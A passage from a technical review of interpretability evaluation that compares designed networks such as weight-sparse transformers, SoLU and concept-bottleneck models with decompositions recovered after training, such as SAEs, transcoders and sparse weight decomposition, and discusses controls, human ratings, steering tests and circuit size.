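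TopK language models and the constrained models in *Sparse Transformer* need similar controls. An untrained model with the same width and limit on active neurons as the main constrained model in *Sparse Transformer* would show how much of that model's lead in readability over the dense models comes from the limit itself. The decomposition recovered after training would need its own control, such as an SAE with a random encoder. Comparing the two networks' gains over their controls would be better than comparing their raw scores.

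Another control takes less work because it needs no new network. Researchers can pair each part with the explanation written for another part and repeat the test. If the wrong explanations score nearly as well as the right ones, the explanations are too broad or the test passages are too easy.

### Explaining single weights

Most scores apply to neurons or features, but in a weight-sparse transformer a single weight may be readable. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, built a system that explains when a weight matters. They tested it on MLP weights in four models:

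- the weight-sparse Python model of Gao and colleagues, with about 99% of its weights at zero;
- Drori's weight-sparse model of simple stories, with about 98% at zero;
- Drori's dense model with the same architecture;
- Pythia-70M, a dense model trained on a broad collection of text.

The system sets one weight to zero and compares the model's predictions with and without it at every token. It selects the positions where the predictions change most, which together account for 90% of the total KL divergence, and shows them to a language model with eight tokens of context on each side. The language model writes a short Python function, called a predicate, that returns "true" where the weight should matter. For one weight in the Python model, the predicate checks whether the current token is "import" or "from".

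The system then tests whether the predicate finds the right places. Let CE_0 be the loss of the intact model and CE_∅ the loss with the weight removed everywhere, so the weight's total effect is

ΔCE = CE_∅ − CE_0.

Let CE_f be the loss when the weight is present only where the predicate f is true, and CE_¬f the loss when it is present only where f is false. Then

recovery = 1 − (CE_f − CE_0) / ΔCE

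inverse = 1 − (CE_¬f − CE_0) / ΔCE

score = min(recovery, 1 − inverse).

Suppose the intact loss is 2.3400 and removing the weight raises it to 2.3404. If keeping the weight only where the predicate f is true gives 2.3401, recovery is 0.75. If keeping it only where f is false gives 2.3403, the inverse is 0.25. The score is then 0.75, which is the threshold for calling a weight interpretable. The system generates 100 predicates for each weight and keeps the one that scores best.

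The inverse doesn't guard against predicates that are too broad, although Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim present it as doing so. A predicate that is always true has a recovery of 1 and an inverse of 0, so its score is perfect. If a weight's effects at different tokens simply add up, recovery and inverse sum to 1, and the two parts of the score are the same number. The sum is close to 1 in most of their examples. A separate rule excludes overly broad predicates by requiring that a predicate be true at no more than half of all positions. Under this rule, a random predicate scores at most about 0.5. The rule is still lenient, since a predicate that covers half the text passes if the weight's average effect is three times as large there as elsewhere.

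With 100 attempts per weight, some predicates will fit the text by chance, so the system retests the chosen one on new text. The strictest measure counts a weight only if its average score across ten separate samples passes the threshold and is reliably above what an uninterpretable weight would get.

| Model | Same text | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
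| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* reports the rates in the middle column. The abstract's range of 12–31% matches none of the columns.

Testing on more text lowers every rate but widens the relative gap between sparse and dense models. In Drori's pair of models, the sparse model's rate is 1.6 times the dense model's on the original text and 6.4 times on the ten new samples. The second ratio is uncertain because the dense model's rate is so low. Varying each rate by one standard error gives a range of about 4 to 12.

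Noise may explain part of the widening. Removing a single weight from a dense model usually changes the loss very little, so the weight's score varies more from one sample to the next, and the strictest measure rejects unreliable scores. In the sparse models, 85–90% of the variation in scores reflects stable differences between weights, compared with 47% in Pythia. Some dense weights may have a good explanation that would pass only with much more text.

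A dense model also spreads its computation over more weights. If 98% of the weights in Drori's sparse model are zero, the dense model has 50 times as many nonzero weights. On the strictest measure, it would have about eight times as many explainable weights, though they would be a much smaller share of its weights. The share matters more to someone who wants to understand the whole network, but a single weight doesn't account for the same amount of computation in both models.

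Comparing weights with similar effects helps with both problems. In the sparse models, roughly a quarter of the weights whose removal changes the loss by at least 0.0001 nats passed the strictest test. Very few weights in the dense models had effects that large, and their explanations did worse on new text. This is evidence that sparse training makes individual weights more readable, but the dense sample is too small for a precise comparison.

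Changing the language model shifts the rates by up to about 30 percentage points, about as much as the widest gap between the four models in the table. Stronger language models give higher rates. The four models in the table stayed in the same order with Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-4o, so the ranking is much more trustworthy than the percentages. Rates from studies that use different language models aren't comparable.

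Differences between the networks limit what the ranking shows. The Python model and Pythia differ in size, vocabulary and training text, and words such as "import" may make code easier to describe with simple rules. Only Drori's models share an architecture and training text, so they give the best comparison. But Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report a loss of 2.98 for the sparse model and don't report the dense model's loss, so they don't establish that the two perform equally well. A dense model of the same size would normally have a lower loss.

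The format of the explanations also affects the scores. Most of the predicates check a single token, and few go beyond two or three neighboring ones. One weight in the Python model makes a closing quotation mark less likely while the model is still inside a string. When the predicate could use only the current token, the best score was −0.98, because you can't tell from a quotation mark alone whether it opens or closes the string. With up to eight earlier tokens, the score rose to 0.83. A weight that depends on the subject of a sentence, or on something a paragraph earlier, could have a clear role and still fail. The rates are therefore lower bounds in this respect, and the format favors models whose weights respond to nearby words.

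A predicate also describes only when a weight matters, not what it does, but it can add detail to the explanation of a neuron. For example, one neuron in Drori's sparse model looks like a detector of speech verbs such as "whispered". Some of its incoming weights increase its activation on speech verbs, others reduce it on "thought" and "believed", and several respond to commas and periods. Only the 20 strongest of its 86 nonzero incoming weights had effects large enough to analyze.

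Zero weights need to be treated separately, because only the explanation rates for nonzero weights provide evidence of interpretability. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim call zero weights trivially interpretable and therefore conclude that the great majority of the parameters in their sparse models have explanations. On this measure, even an untrained network with 99% of its weights at zero would score at least 99%, whatever its other weights did.

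This study compares the weights of sparse models with the raw weights of dense ones, which few researchers expect to be readable, so it doesn't compare designed parts with recovered ones. A parameter decomposition of Drori's dense model would be a fairer comparison. The same test would work on its components, because researchers can remove a component and restore it only where a predicate is true. An untrained sparse network would also be a useful control, but its loss is poor with or without any given weight, so the score would have to use changes in its predictions instead of changes in its loss.

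### Scores that training optimized

A network can also get a good score because its developers trained it to. Steerling-8B, the Guide Labs model with a concept module before its output layer, is the clearest example. Madsen and colleagues evaluate it with four measures, and three of them correspond directly to a term in the training objective:

| Measure | What it tests | Value | Direct training term |
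|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | Does the module detect the labeled concepts in new text? | 0.002 | Yes |
| Independence loss | Do named and unnamed concepts carry separate information? | 1.55 | Yes |
| Concept contribution | How much of the output score comes through the concepts? | 0.876 | Yes |
| Concept alignment | Do a concept's top output tokens fit its label? | 3.77 of 5 | Not in pretraining |

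A measure can still be useful after a network has trained on it. Language models train on cross-entropy loss, and a low loss on new text is still good evidence that they predict well. Detecting labeled concepts in new text is similar. Training on a measure is riskier when the measure is only a proxy for what people want, because training can then improve the measure without improving what they want.

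Concept contribution shows how this can happen. For an output token y with output weights W_y, it is

(|k·W_y| + |u·W_y|) / (|k·W_y| + |u·W_y| + |ε·W_y|),

where k is the named part of the final hidden state, u the unnamed part and ε the residual. If Guide Labs had removed the residual, the value would be 1 by construction. A model could also score 1 by putting everything into unnamed concepts, without using a single label. The absolute values cause another problem. If the named part adds 5 to a token's score, the unnamed part subtracts 5 and the residual adds 1, the contribution is 91%, although the net score comes entirely from the residual.

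The concept loss is hard to judge without a baseline, because nearly all of the 33,732 named concepts are absent from any given passage. If the loss is an average over all of them and a typical passage contains seven, a detector that assigned every concept the same small probability regardless of the text would also score about 0.002.

Concept alignment is better evidence because most of it came from pretraining, where no term rewarded it directly. A language model rates how well the output tokens that a concept most promotes fit the concept's label. The average rating was 3.73 at the end of pretraining. It rose only to 3.77 in the next training stage, which added a term that pushed each concept's output toward words typical of that concept.

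*Steerling-8B*, a short forum post, objects that training the module to match labels could make the model look interpretable even if the labeled concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. Taken literally, this is wrong about the last step, where the output layer adds the contributions of k, u and ε. Removing an active concept there changes the output tokens' scores by a known amount.

The objection is stronger if it concerns what the labels mean. A variable labeled "sports" could also carry information about gender, to use Madsen and colleagues' own example. The variable would still affect the output, but its label would describe only part of that effect. During pretraining, the correct labels often replaced the module's own predictions, which left less room for hidden information. The next stage phased out this replacement, so a concept's strength could again carry information other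 than its label.

Madsen and colleagues also tested whether they could change the output by adding a concept's direction to the hidden states of earlier layers. On the pretrained model, about a third of the less frequent concepts never became active in the module, however strongly they added the direction. They attribute this to the lack of such interventions during training. That explanation is plausible, but the result still shows that a correct label did not guarantee that the model would respond to the concept's direction.

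A language model rated how strongly each of 72 random concepts appeared in the text, from 0 to 2. The average was 0.03 without an intervention, 0.91 with the concept named in the prompt and 1.07 with its direction added. The text was much less fluent with the added direction than with the prompt. The rating rose to 1.25 after the next training stage, which included direct practice at responding to added concepts. In a smaller experiment, further training gave 1.21 without this practice and 1.24 with it. So most of the improvement in this rating probably didn't come from practicing the tested task, although the practice did make the text more fluent.

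A small concept model trained on shuffled labels would be a useful control. Each concept would keep its name but get another concept's labels. Concept contribution and independence could stay as good, because neither measure uses the meaning of the names. The module could also learn to detect the shuffled labels, since they would still follow consistent patterns in the text. Only alignment would have to fall, because the output tokens would no longer fit the names. To compare Steerling-8B with an SAE, researchers could give the features of both, without names, to the same explainer and judge, and test the explanations on new text. Neither the concept module nor the SAE would have been trained on that score.

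## Human judgement and practical use

A high automated score means that one language model could use another's description of a part. People might still find the part hard to understand, or see a pattern that the language models missed, so some researchers ask people to judge. In the usual test, a rater looks at passages that activate a part and decides whether they have something in common. The answer depends on what the rater expects, which passages are shown and how broad a shared theme can be and still count.

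### What a fair rating needs

Raters who know which network a part comes from may look harder for a pattern in parts from the network they favor. The experimenter should mix the parts in random order and hide their source. Even then, raters may recognize the source from the highlighting alone, because SAE features are inactive on nearly every token, whereas the neurons of a dense model are often weakly active on many. Asking raters to guess the source afterwards would show whether the blinding worked.

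The parts that people rate should be a random sample from each network, since researchers who publish a circuit tend to choose a clear one. Rating is slow, so these samples are usually small. If 50% of one network's parts are readable and 60% of the other's are, a study needs about 385 parts from each network to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At a minute and a half per part, one person would need about 19 hours to rate all 770.

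Raters also need to see both networks' components displayed in the same way, with the same number of passages of the same length, drawn from the same range of activation strengths, and with the same amount of text before and after the active token. They need a written criterion that specifies how many of the examples a description has to cover and how broad it may be. The criterion should also set a time limit, because a rater who has two minutes will probably miss a pattern that takes ten minutes to find.

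### Softmax linear units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, had people rate the neurons of an early designed network in much this way. Their unit replaces the activation function in a transformer's MLPs with

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x),

where x is the list of values in the layer and the softmax turns them into positive weights that sum to 1. Large values suppress small ones:

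SoLU(4, 1, 4, 1) ≈ (2, 0, 2, 0)

SoLU(4, 0, 0, 0) ≈ (4, 0, 0, 0)

SoLU(1, 1, 1, 1) = (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼).

A feature that has its own neuron passes through almost unchanged, while one spread evenly over four neurons shrinks to a quarter of its size. This creates pressure during training to line features up with neurons.

On its own, this change made a model perform like one 30–50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding a LayerNorm, a step that subtracts the layer's mean and divides by its standard deviation. SoLU models from 1 to 64 layers then performed like ordinary models between 5% smaller and 5% larger, a difference of at most 0.01 nats in most cases. The two kinds of model were also the same size and trained at almost the same speed, which makes them unusually well matched for comparison. The SoLU models did seem slightly better at arithmetic, and the ordinary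 ones slightly better at trivia questions.

For each of five model sizes, the raters saw 60 random neurons from the SoLU model and 60 from the ordinary one, without knowing which was which. This blinding was important because the raters were some of the paper's own authors. They typically saw 20 snippets of text per neuron, with the strong activations highlighted, and had one to two minutes. A neuron counted as interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of its strongest activations.

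| Model size | Ordinary neurons rated interpretable | SoLU neurons rated interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 layers | about 35% | about 60% |
| 64 layers | 33% | 42% |

With 60 neurons on each side, the difference has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. The 25-point gap across four model sizes is too large to be chance, but the 9-point gap in the largest model could easily be. Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which take longer than two minutes to recognize.

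The raters also judged 60 neurons from a 16-layer model that had the extra LayerNorm but not SoLU. This model scored about halfway between the other two, so part of the gain may come from an ordinary normalization step. Two raters found about 40% of ordinary neurons and 60% of SoLU neurons interpretable, while the third found about 20% and 60%. The third rater was apparently less willing to ignore weak activations. The choice of criterion can therefore change the size of an advantage even when every rater is blind.

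The LayerNorm can also amplify suppressed features. Suppose a feature raises two of four neurons to 1 and leaves the others at 0. SoLU turns this into about (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0). If the feature raised them to 4 instead, the result would be about (1.96, 1.96, 0, 0). LayerNorm converts both into (1, 1, −1, −1), so later layers receive the same input in both cases. Elhage and colleagues interpreted the values before LayerNorm, where the first pattern looks negligible. A feature spread over several neurons can therefore be nearly invisible to a rater and still affect the output, at least when no single neuron dominates the layer.

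One of the researchers looked for signs of this in a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially as descriptions of body parts. Among roughly a thousand examples, weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to those words after LayerNorm than before it. This check was informal and not blinded, but it fits the loss results, since performance recovered only when LayerNorm let such features through.

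Elhage and colleagues at first considered SoLU an improvement on balance, because it made many features readable that they had not understood before. They later became more pessimistic about the rating. The strongest examples show only whether a neuron has one meaning when it is strongly active, and a design that favors large activations can improve those examples while moving other features into small activations. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues therefore drew examples from the full range of activations when they compared SAE features with neurons. A comparison of designed and recovered parts needs to do the same, since either method can improve the strongest examples without improving the rest.

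### Choosing between images

Raters can also show that they understand a part by predicting how it responds to new inputs. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel showed people the images that activated a unit most and least, then asked them which of two new images activated it more strongly. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, and because each question has a right answer, raters can't raise the score by accepting vague themes.

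The study collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units from nine vision models. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which dates from 2014, and the latest ones seemed harder. In a 2024 follow-up, *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel replaced the participants with an automatic measure that agreed well with human results. Across 835 models, better classifiers tended to have less interpretable units, so comparing networks of unequal ability can mislead. However, the human test, like the SoLU ratings, relied on extreme activations.

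### How the judged baseline moved

A designed network has to be more interpretable than the ordinary neurons in such studies, and recent work has sharply raised that baseline. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that most neurons in modern language models are readable without any decomposition. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability startup, and earlier started OpenAI's project to explain neurons automatically.

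Based on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the model's neuron poles have one main function, about 7% have two related ones, and 2–4% remain unexplained. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. Hindustan Times also reports an estimate that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in the much older GPT-2 XL have one main meaning. In 2023, the OpenAI project had interpreted only 1.7% of that model's neurons.

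| Year | Ordinary network | Judge | What was measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Transformers with 1 to 40 layers | People, 1–2 minutes per neuron | One rule covers 80% of the strongest activations | about 35% |
| 2023 | GPT-2 XL | GPT-4 | Explanation scores well, by the most generous measure | 1.7% |
| 2023 | One-layer transformer | A person with a 14-point rubric | Score of the median neuron | 0 points |
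| 2026 | GPT-2 XL | Cammarata with AI tools | Neuron has one main meaning | about 70% |
| 2026 | Qwen3-32B | Audits at Goodfire | Pole has one main job | about 90% |

GPT-2 XL has the same weights as in 2023, so the rise from 1.7% to 70% comes entirely from the judging. With 500 neurons, the sampling error is only about 4 points either way. But the 2023 figure measures how often GPT-4 could write an explanation that passed an automatic score, and OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* notes that GPT-4's explanations were worse than people's. The figure also depends on the cutoff. Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, or about 0.3%, had an explanation that scored at least 0.8. In 2022, people had found about 35% of ordinary neurons interpretable, although in other models. Human judgement has therefore probably changed much less than the rise from 1.7% to 70% suggests.

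The GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-32B results differ in both the network and the unit counted. A neuron that responds to legal terms when its activation is positive and to birds when it is negative would count as two readable poles, although the neuron as a whole has two unrelated meanings. Cammarata also says that the percentage depends on how weak an activation has to be before one ignores it, and on what counts as one thing. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviewed the essay and the reactions to it, considers the essay solid work but likewise rejects comparing 1.7% directly with 90%.

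Some of the improvement comes from better tools and more patience. One neuron responds to text about the Titanic, but a tool that looked only at the preceding text made it seem to have several unrelated functions. Often the neuron was detecting that the word "boat" came next. Another neuron in a large model was active mostly on "pr", but also on encoded web addresses and some Bengali. When decoded and translated, these were also "pr" words. A rater with two minutes and no translation would have marked this neuron as uninterpretable.

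The criterion has also become broader. One neuron in the vision model InceptionV1 responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and researchers long cited it as proof that a single neuron can mix unrelated things. Cammarata now describes it as a detector of pointed, V-shaped contours. This description could have been proved wrong, but the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames and doesn't respond to a snail's shell. A broad description without such a test is less convincing, because a rater with enough freedom can find something that almost any list has in common. The newsletter Hyperdimensional gives the example of an imaginary neuron that responds to sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and insulin, which are all produced in Italy.

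Neel Nanda leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and was one of the researchers behind SoLU. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he thinks the essay defines single-meaning neurons too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He also worries that understanding part of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee understanding all of it. A neuron for pointed objects might do something different when active together with another neuron, and a rater who looks at one neuron at a time would miss this.

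To estimate how much of a high rating comes from a lenient criterion, a rater can judge random directions, which are random mixtures of neurons, under the same rules. If most of them pass too, the criterion is too broad. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to the essay, includes random-direction baselines and tests its descriptions of neurons in several ways, including detection and simulation. This makes the paper a better basis for comparison than the headline percentages.

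### Raw neurons as a third arm

A comparison of designed and recovered parts therefore also needs to include the dense model's raw neurons, judged by the same raters with the same criterion. Suppose raters find 75% of a weight-sparse transformer's neurons readable and 80% of an SAE's features. If they find 35% of the dense model's neurons readable, both methods have helped a great deal, but if they find 70%, neither has helped much, and the extra compute is hard to justify on grounds of readability. A figure for raw neurons from an earlier study can't be used here, because the table shows that such figures depend heavily on the judge.

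The dense model should also have a modern architecture. When Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary architectural improvements and no change in size or training data, the share of readable neurons in its last layer rose from almost none to 99–100%, even though the improvements weren't meant to make the model readable. If only the designed network has such improvements, evaluators would attribute their effect to the constraint.

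Ratings near 90% also leave little room to separate the methods. A stricter criterion could restore the differences, for example by requiring a description to cover weak activations too. Weak activations matter because removing them raises the loss. According to *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues kept only the strongest 320 of 4,096 expert neurons per layer and token in a mixture-of-experts model, and the loss rose by 2.9%, which would be about 0.06 nats for a loss of 2. Raw neurons describe the network exactly only if the reader considers all of them.

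The share of readable neurons is also a poor guide to how many neurons someone has to read. In tests by inneratom-ai on 23 open models, larger models could reach the same 2.9% limit with a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it still needed about 20 times as many at each token. The percentage of readable neurons can therefore rise while the explanation for each prediction gets longer.

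### Predicting how the full model fails

If people understand a network, they should be able to predict its behaviour on inputs they haven't seen. Gao and colleagues made such predictions using their bracket circuit, which measures nesting depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. A second attention head makes the model close two brackets only if this average exceeds a threshold.

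Suppose each open bracket contributes 1 to the sum. After ten tokens, a flat list with one open bracket has an average of 0.1 and a nested list with two has 0.2, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. After 50 tokens, the nested list's average is only 0.04, so the model is expected to close it with one bracket instead of two.

In the full sparse model, errors on long lists varied with the strength of the depth signal, as they should if the explanation is right. Gao and colleagues then found that long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. This is evidence that the weakness isn't peculiar to sparse training, and so studying a designed network revealed a fault in ordinary ones.

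The dense models' errors on long lists are weaker evidence that these models also average over brackets. Small models tend to do worse as the relevant text gets further away, so someone might have predicted these errors without seeing the circuit. A more specific test would add open brackets to the long list to bring the average back up, or shorten the list while keeping the distance to its first bracket the same. If the dense models' errors changed as the averaging rule predicts, a shared mechanism would be much more likely.

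This result also does not show that designed parts lead to better predictions than recovered ones, because nobody made predictions from an SAE or transcoder circuit for the same task. To compare them, two teams could spend equal time on the two networks and write down their predictions before running either model on new inputs. A third group would make predictions using only examples of each model's behavior. The value of a decomposition would be how much it improves predictions over this group's, since some behavior is easy to guess without looking inside the model.

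### Readable features and steering

Understanding a network should also help people change what it does. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs with more readable features are better for steering. Steering pushes a model's output toward a concept by adding a feature's direction to the model's activations. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five SAE designs and six sparsity levels, and measured interpretability with an automated detection score.

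To steer with feature f, they changed an activation vector x to

x + α · m_f · v_f,

where v_f is the feature's decoder direction, m_f sets its typical scale and α is the strength. A language model rated the resulting text from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept (C), how well it followed the instruction (I) and fluency (F). The steering score is the harmonic mean,

3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F).

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but a zero on any of the three makes the score zero. So a feature that fills the text with its concept but ruins everything else can't score well. For each feature, Wang and colleagues tried six strengths, chose the one that scored best on five instructions, and measured its score on five others.

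They compared the two rankings of SAEs with Kendall's rank correlation. Apart from a correction for ties, this is

τ = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) / all pairs.

Across all 90 SAEs, τ was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Given two SAEs, the one with more readable features was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The relation depended strongly on how many features were active at each token:

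| Active features per token | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| about 50 | 0.54 |
| about 80 | 0.35 |
| about 160 | 0.18 |
| about 320 | 0.18 |
| about 520 | −0.22 |
| about 820 | −0.05 |

Each row covers only 15 SAEs, and chance alone would usually give a value between about −0.37 and 0.37. Only the first row's value is clearly different from zero. If the downward trend is real, a readability score would be a particularly poor guide to steering in a network with many active parts, such as a weight-sparse transformer. But nobody has repeated the test on designed networks.

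Wang and colleagues then selected features by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. This improved the steering score by an average of 52.52% over the best earlier selection method. Among the selected features, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to about zero. They conclude that readability is at best irrelevant for the most effective steering features. In their outline of the method, however, they describe this second correlation as one between interpretability and the *gain* from selection. If so, a correlation of zero would mean that SAEs with readable features gained no more than others, though those SAEs could still be better at steering overall.

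Even the first correlation is too weak for a readability score to replace a test of practical use. If an SAE scores higher on readability than a designed network, we can't infer that its features give more control over the output.

### How tests of use can favor a side

A constraint can directly improve a count or an explanation score. Weight sparsity, for example, reduces the number of edges. But whether a prediction about the full network is right doesn't depend on how many parts led to it, so the constraint improves predictions only if it helps someone work out what the network will do. Editing has a similar advantage as a test, because people can measure the resulting change in behavior without looking at the parts.

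Such tests can still be unfair. Gao and colleagues chose to interpret circuits that seemed simple. A narrow model that writes simple Python is also easier to predict than a general one, and a weak model makes more errors for a circuit to predict. Both networks should therefore be tested on the same randomly chosen tasks, and the predictions should cover correct answers as well as errors.

Steering tends to favor parts recovered after training in one respect, because it needs only a direction that moves the output the right way. An SAE feature can supply that direction even if the SAE activates it on the wrong inputs. Removing a concept is a harder test for an SAE, because the part of the activation it fails to reconstruct may still carry the concept. Removal can also be difficult in a network trained in parts, because the concept may be spread over several of them.

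If the designed network is weaker, it may write less fluently even before anyone edits it, and a score that includes fluency would count this against its parts. Reporting the change from each network's unedited score would reduce this problem. A steering test based on general instructions can't be used on a model that can only handle Python, so the comparison would need to test a change that both networks can make to their output, such as switching the type of a closing quotation mark.

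The amount of searching can matter more than any of this. Better feature selection improved Wang and colleagues' steering scores by half without changing the SAEs, so a team that tried more features or steering strengths on one network could make it score higher even if its parts were worse. As with pruning, both networks need the same number of attempts.

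## A test at equal loss and equal weight count

Yan and colleagues ran one of the few direct comparisons of a network decomposed after training with one trained in parts. They turned GPT-2 Small, a dense model with 124 million parameters, into a network of sparse parts and compared its circuits with those of a weight-sparse transformer of the same dimensions. The two networks had almost the same loss and the same number of nonzero weights in their transformer blocks. The parts recovered from GPT-2 Small did about as well as the weight-sparse transformer on two tasks and much better on two others, but this result depends heavily on how the weight-sparse transformer was trained and pruned.

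### Splitting a matrix into two sparse ones

Sparse Weight Decomposition (SWD) replaces a trained weight matrix W with the product of two sparse matrices:

W ≈ AB.

If W has d_in rows and d_out columns, A is d_in × m and B is m × d_out. Each of the m coordinates between them is a unit. Unit i reads the layer's input h through column A_i and writes along row B_i:

z_i = h · A_i

hAB = Σ z_i B_i.

Ablating a unit changes only one term of the sum. Unlike a transcoder feature, an SWD unit has no activation function, so it is almost never exactly zero. Counting the active units at each token would therefore make SWD look dense.

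The method looks for factors that reproduce the matrix's output on real activations:

minimize the average of ‖hW − hAB‖², subject to ‖A‖₀ + ‖B‖₀ ≤ K,

where K is the number of nonzero entries allowed in both factors together. Finding the best solution is computationally infeasible, so Yan and colleagues use an approximate method from model compression. It improves one factor while holding the other fixed, keeps the largest entries, and then switches factors. All it needs from the text is a table of how the inputs vary together, and a few thousand tokens can be enough to estimate that.

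Another version uses no text and approximates W directly. It raises the loss more when the factors are very sparse, but it could greatly reduce the compute needed to decompose many snapshots of a training run.

### One matrix at a time

The first test replaced a single matrix, the MLP output projection in layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, which has 3,072 × 768 weights. Yan and colleagues fitted SWD, two transcoders and a parameter decomposition to it, and chose versions with nearly equal loss:

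| Method | Tokens used for fitting | Replacement error (nats) | Connections per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWD, 768 units | 16,384 | 0.0009 | 1,536 on average |
| Transcoder, 3,072 features | 2.05 million | 0.0005 | 3,840 |
| Transcoder, 12,288 features | 2.05 million | 0.0010 | 3,840 |
| Parameter decomposition, 3,072 components | 4.19 million | 0.0009 | 3,840 |

They ranked each method's units by their estimated contribution to the right answer, kept the top k, and measured how many edges the circuit needed. On all four tasks, SWD needed markedly fewer edges than the other methods for the same sufficiency or necessity. It also needed fewer units. The edge results were similar for one matrix in each of four Qwen models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, although two baselines for the largest model slightly exceeded the matching limit of 0.001 nats.

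Part of SWD's advantage in edge count comes from its units having fewer connections. A transcoder feature has 2.5 times as many connections as an average SWD unit, so a transcoder circuit would have 2.5 times as many edges as an SWD circuit with the same number of units.

In the greater-than task, for example, the model has to continue "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. With zero ablation, the smaller transcoder needed 48 features, or 184,320 edges, to retain full performance. A sparser version of SWD, with an average of 768 connections per unit, needed 12,303 edges, or about 16 units of average size. The 15-fold difference in edges therefore combines roughly a threefold difference in units with a fivefold difference in connections per unit. This version of SWD also had a replacement error of 0.008 nats, so its loss didn't match the transcoder's.

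The test may also have put the other methods at a disadvantage. Transcoders normally replace a whole MLP, but here they approximated a single matrix multiplication. When Yan and colleagues replaced the whole MLP instead, SWD often needed fewer edges for the same necessity, but the transcoder was competitive in several comparisons of sufficiency and unit count.

The test also used a nonstandard parameter decomposition. The original version trains components to preserve the model's final predictions, but it didn't reach a matching loss even after 1.6 billion tokens. Yan and colleagues therefore trained a version to reproduce the matrix's output with only the selected components on. Their version matches the loss more easily but drops the random and adversarial ablations meant to make the components faithful, so the comparison is weak evidence about parameter decomposition in general.

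### Dense factorizations as controls

SWD might need fewer edges because its factors are sparse, or just because it splits the matrix into units. To separate these explanations, Yan and colleagues tried two exact factorizations with dense factors. The first was the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes W as a sum of 768 components with perpendicular read directions and perpendicular write directions. The second used random perpendicular write directions and calculated the read directions that reproduce W. For this one, they averaged the results over ten draws.

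Both factorizations changed the loss by only a few millionths of a nat, so a poor replacement can't explain why their circuits would be worse. Both needed more edges than SWD, but every unit in them has 3,840 connections, so the number of units is again more informative. SWD needed fewer units in most comparisons, though the dense factorizations were competitive on one task and on the easier necessity targets of another. Sparse factors therefore seem to help, but by less than the edge counts suggest.

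Random directions can compete, probably because pruning one matrix leaves the other 47 intact, and those can perform most of the computation. This makes sufficiency a weak test here. In the version of SWD fitted without text, for example, three units were enough to retain 96% of the model's performance on one task.

An important control is missing. The matrix reads from the model's 3,072 MLP neurons, so those neurons already provide an exact factorization:

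W = I · W,

where I is the identity matrix. Each neuron has one read connection and 768 write connections, or 769 in all, about half as many as an average SWD unit in the matched comparison. A neuron circuit would therefore have fewer edges than an SWD circuit unless it needed about twice as many units. This is a serious competitor, since Arora and colleagues found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. Testing it would require no training.

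### Replacing all 48 matrices

To compare SWD with weight-sparse training, Yan and colleagues replaced all the attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small's 12 blocks with sparse factors. The original matrices contain 84.9 million weights, and the factors have 26.77 million nonzero entries. Errors accumulated across layers and raised the loss to 3.90 nats. Yan and colleagues then fine-tuned the nonzero entries to predict text, keeping the others at zero, and the loss fell to 3.44.

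They trained the weight-sparse model from scratch on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages that they also used to fit and test the factors.

| | Factorized GPT-2 | Weight-sparse model |
|---|---|---|
| Nonzero weights in the blocks | 26.77 million | 26.77 million |
| Loss before fine-tuning | 3.90 | not applicable |
| Final loss | 3.44 | 3.45 |
| Tokens counted | 20.6 million | 2,884 million |
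| Greater-than and pronoun circuits | Similar size | Similar size |
| Docstring and indirect-object circuits | Pass | Ablation does little or no damage |

In the pronoun task, the model continues "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" with "he". In the indirect-object task, it completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In the docstring task, it predicts the next argument name in the documentation of a Python function.

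On the last two tasks, removing the weight-sparse model's circuits barely reduced its preference for the right answer, and sometimes increased it. Taken at face value, this means the designed network had worse circuits even though it was trained on 140 times as many tokens.

### What the matching leaves out

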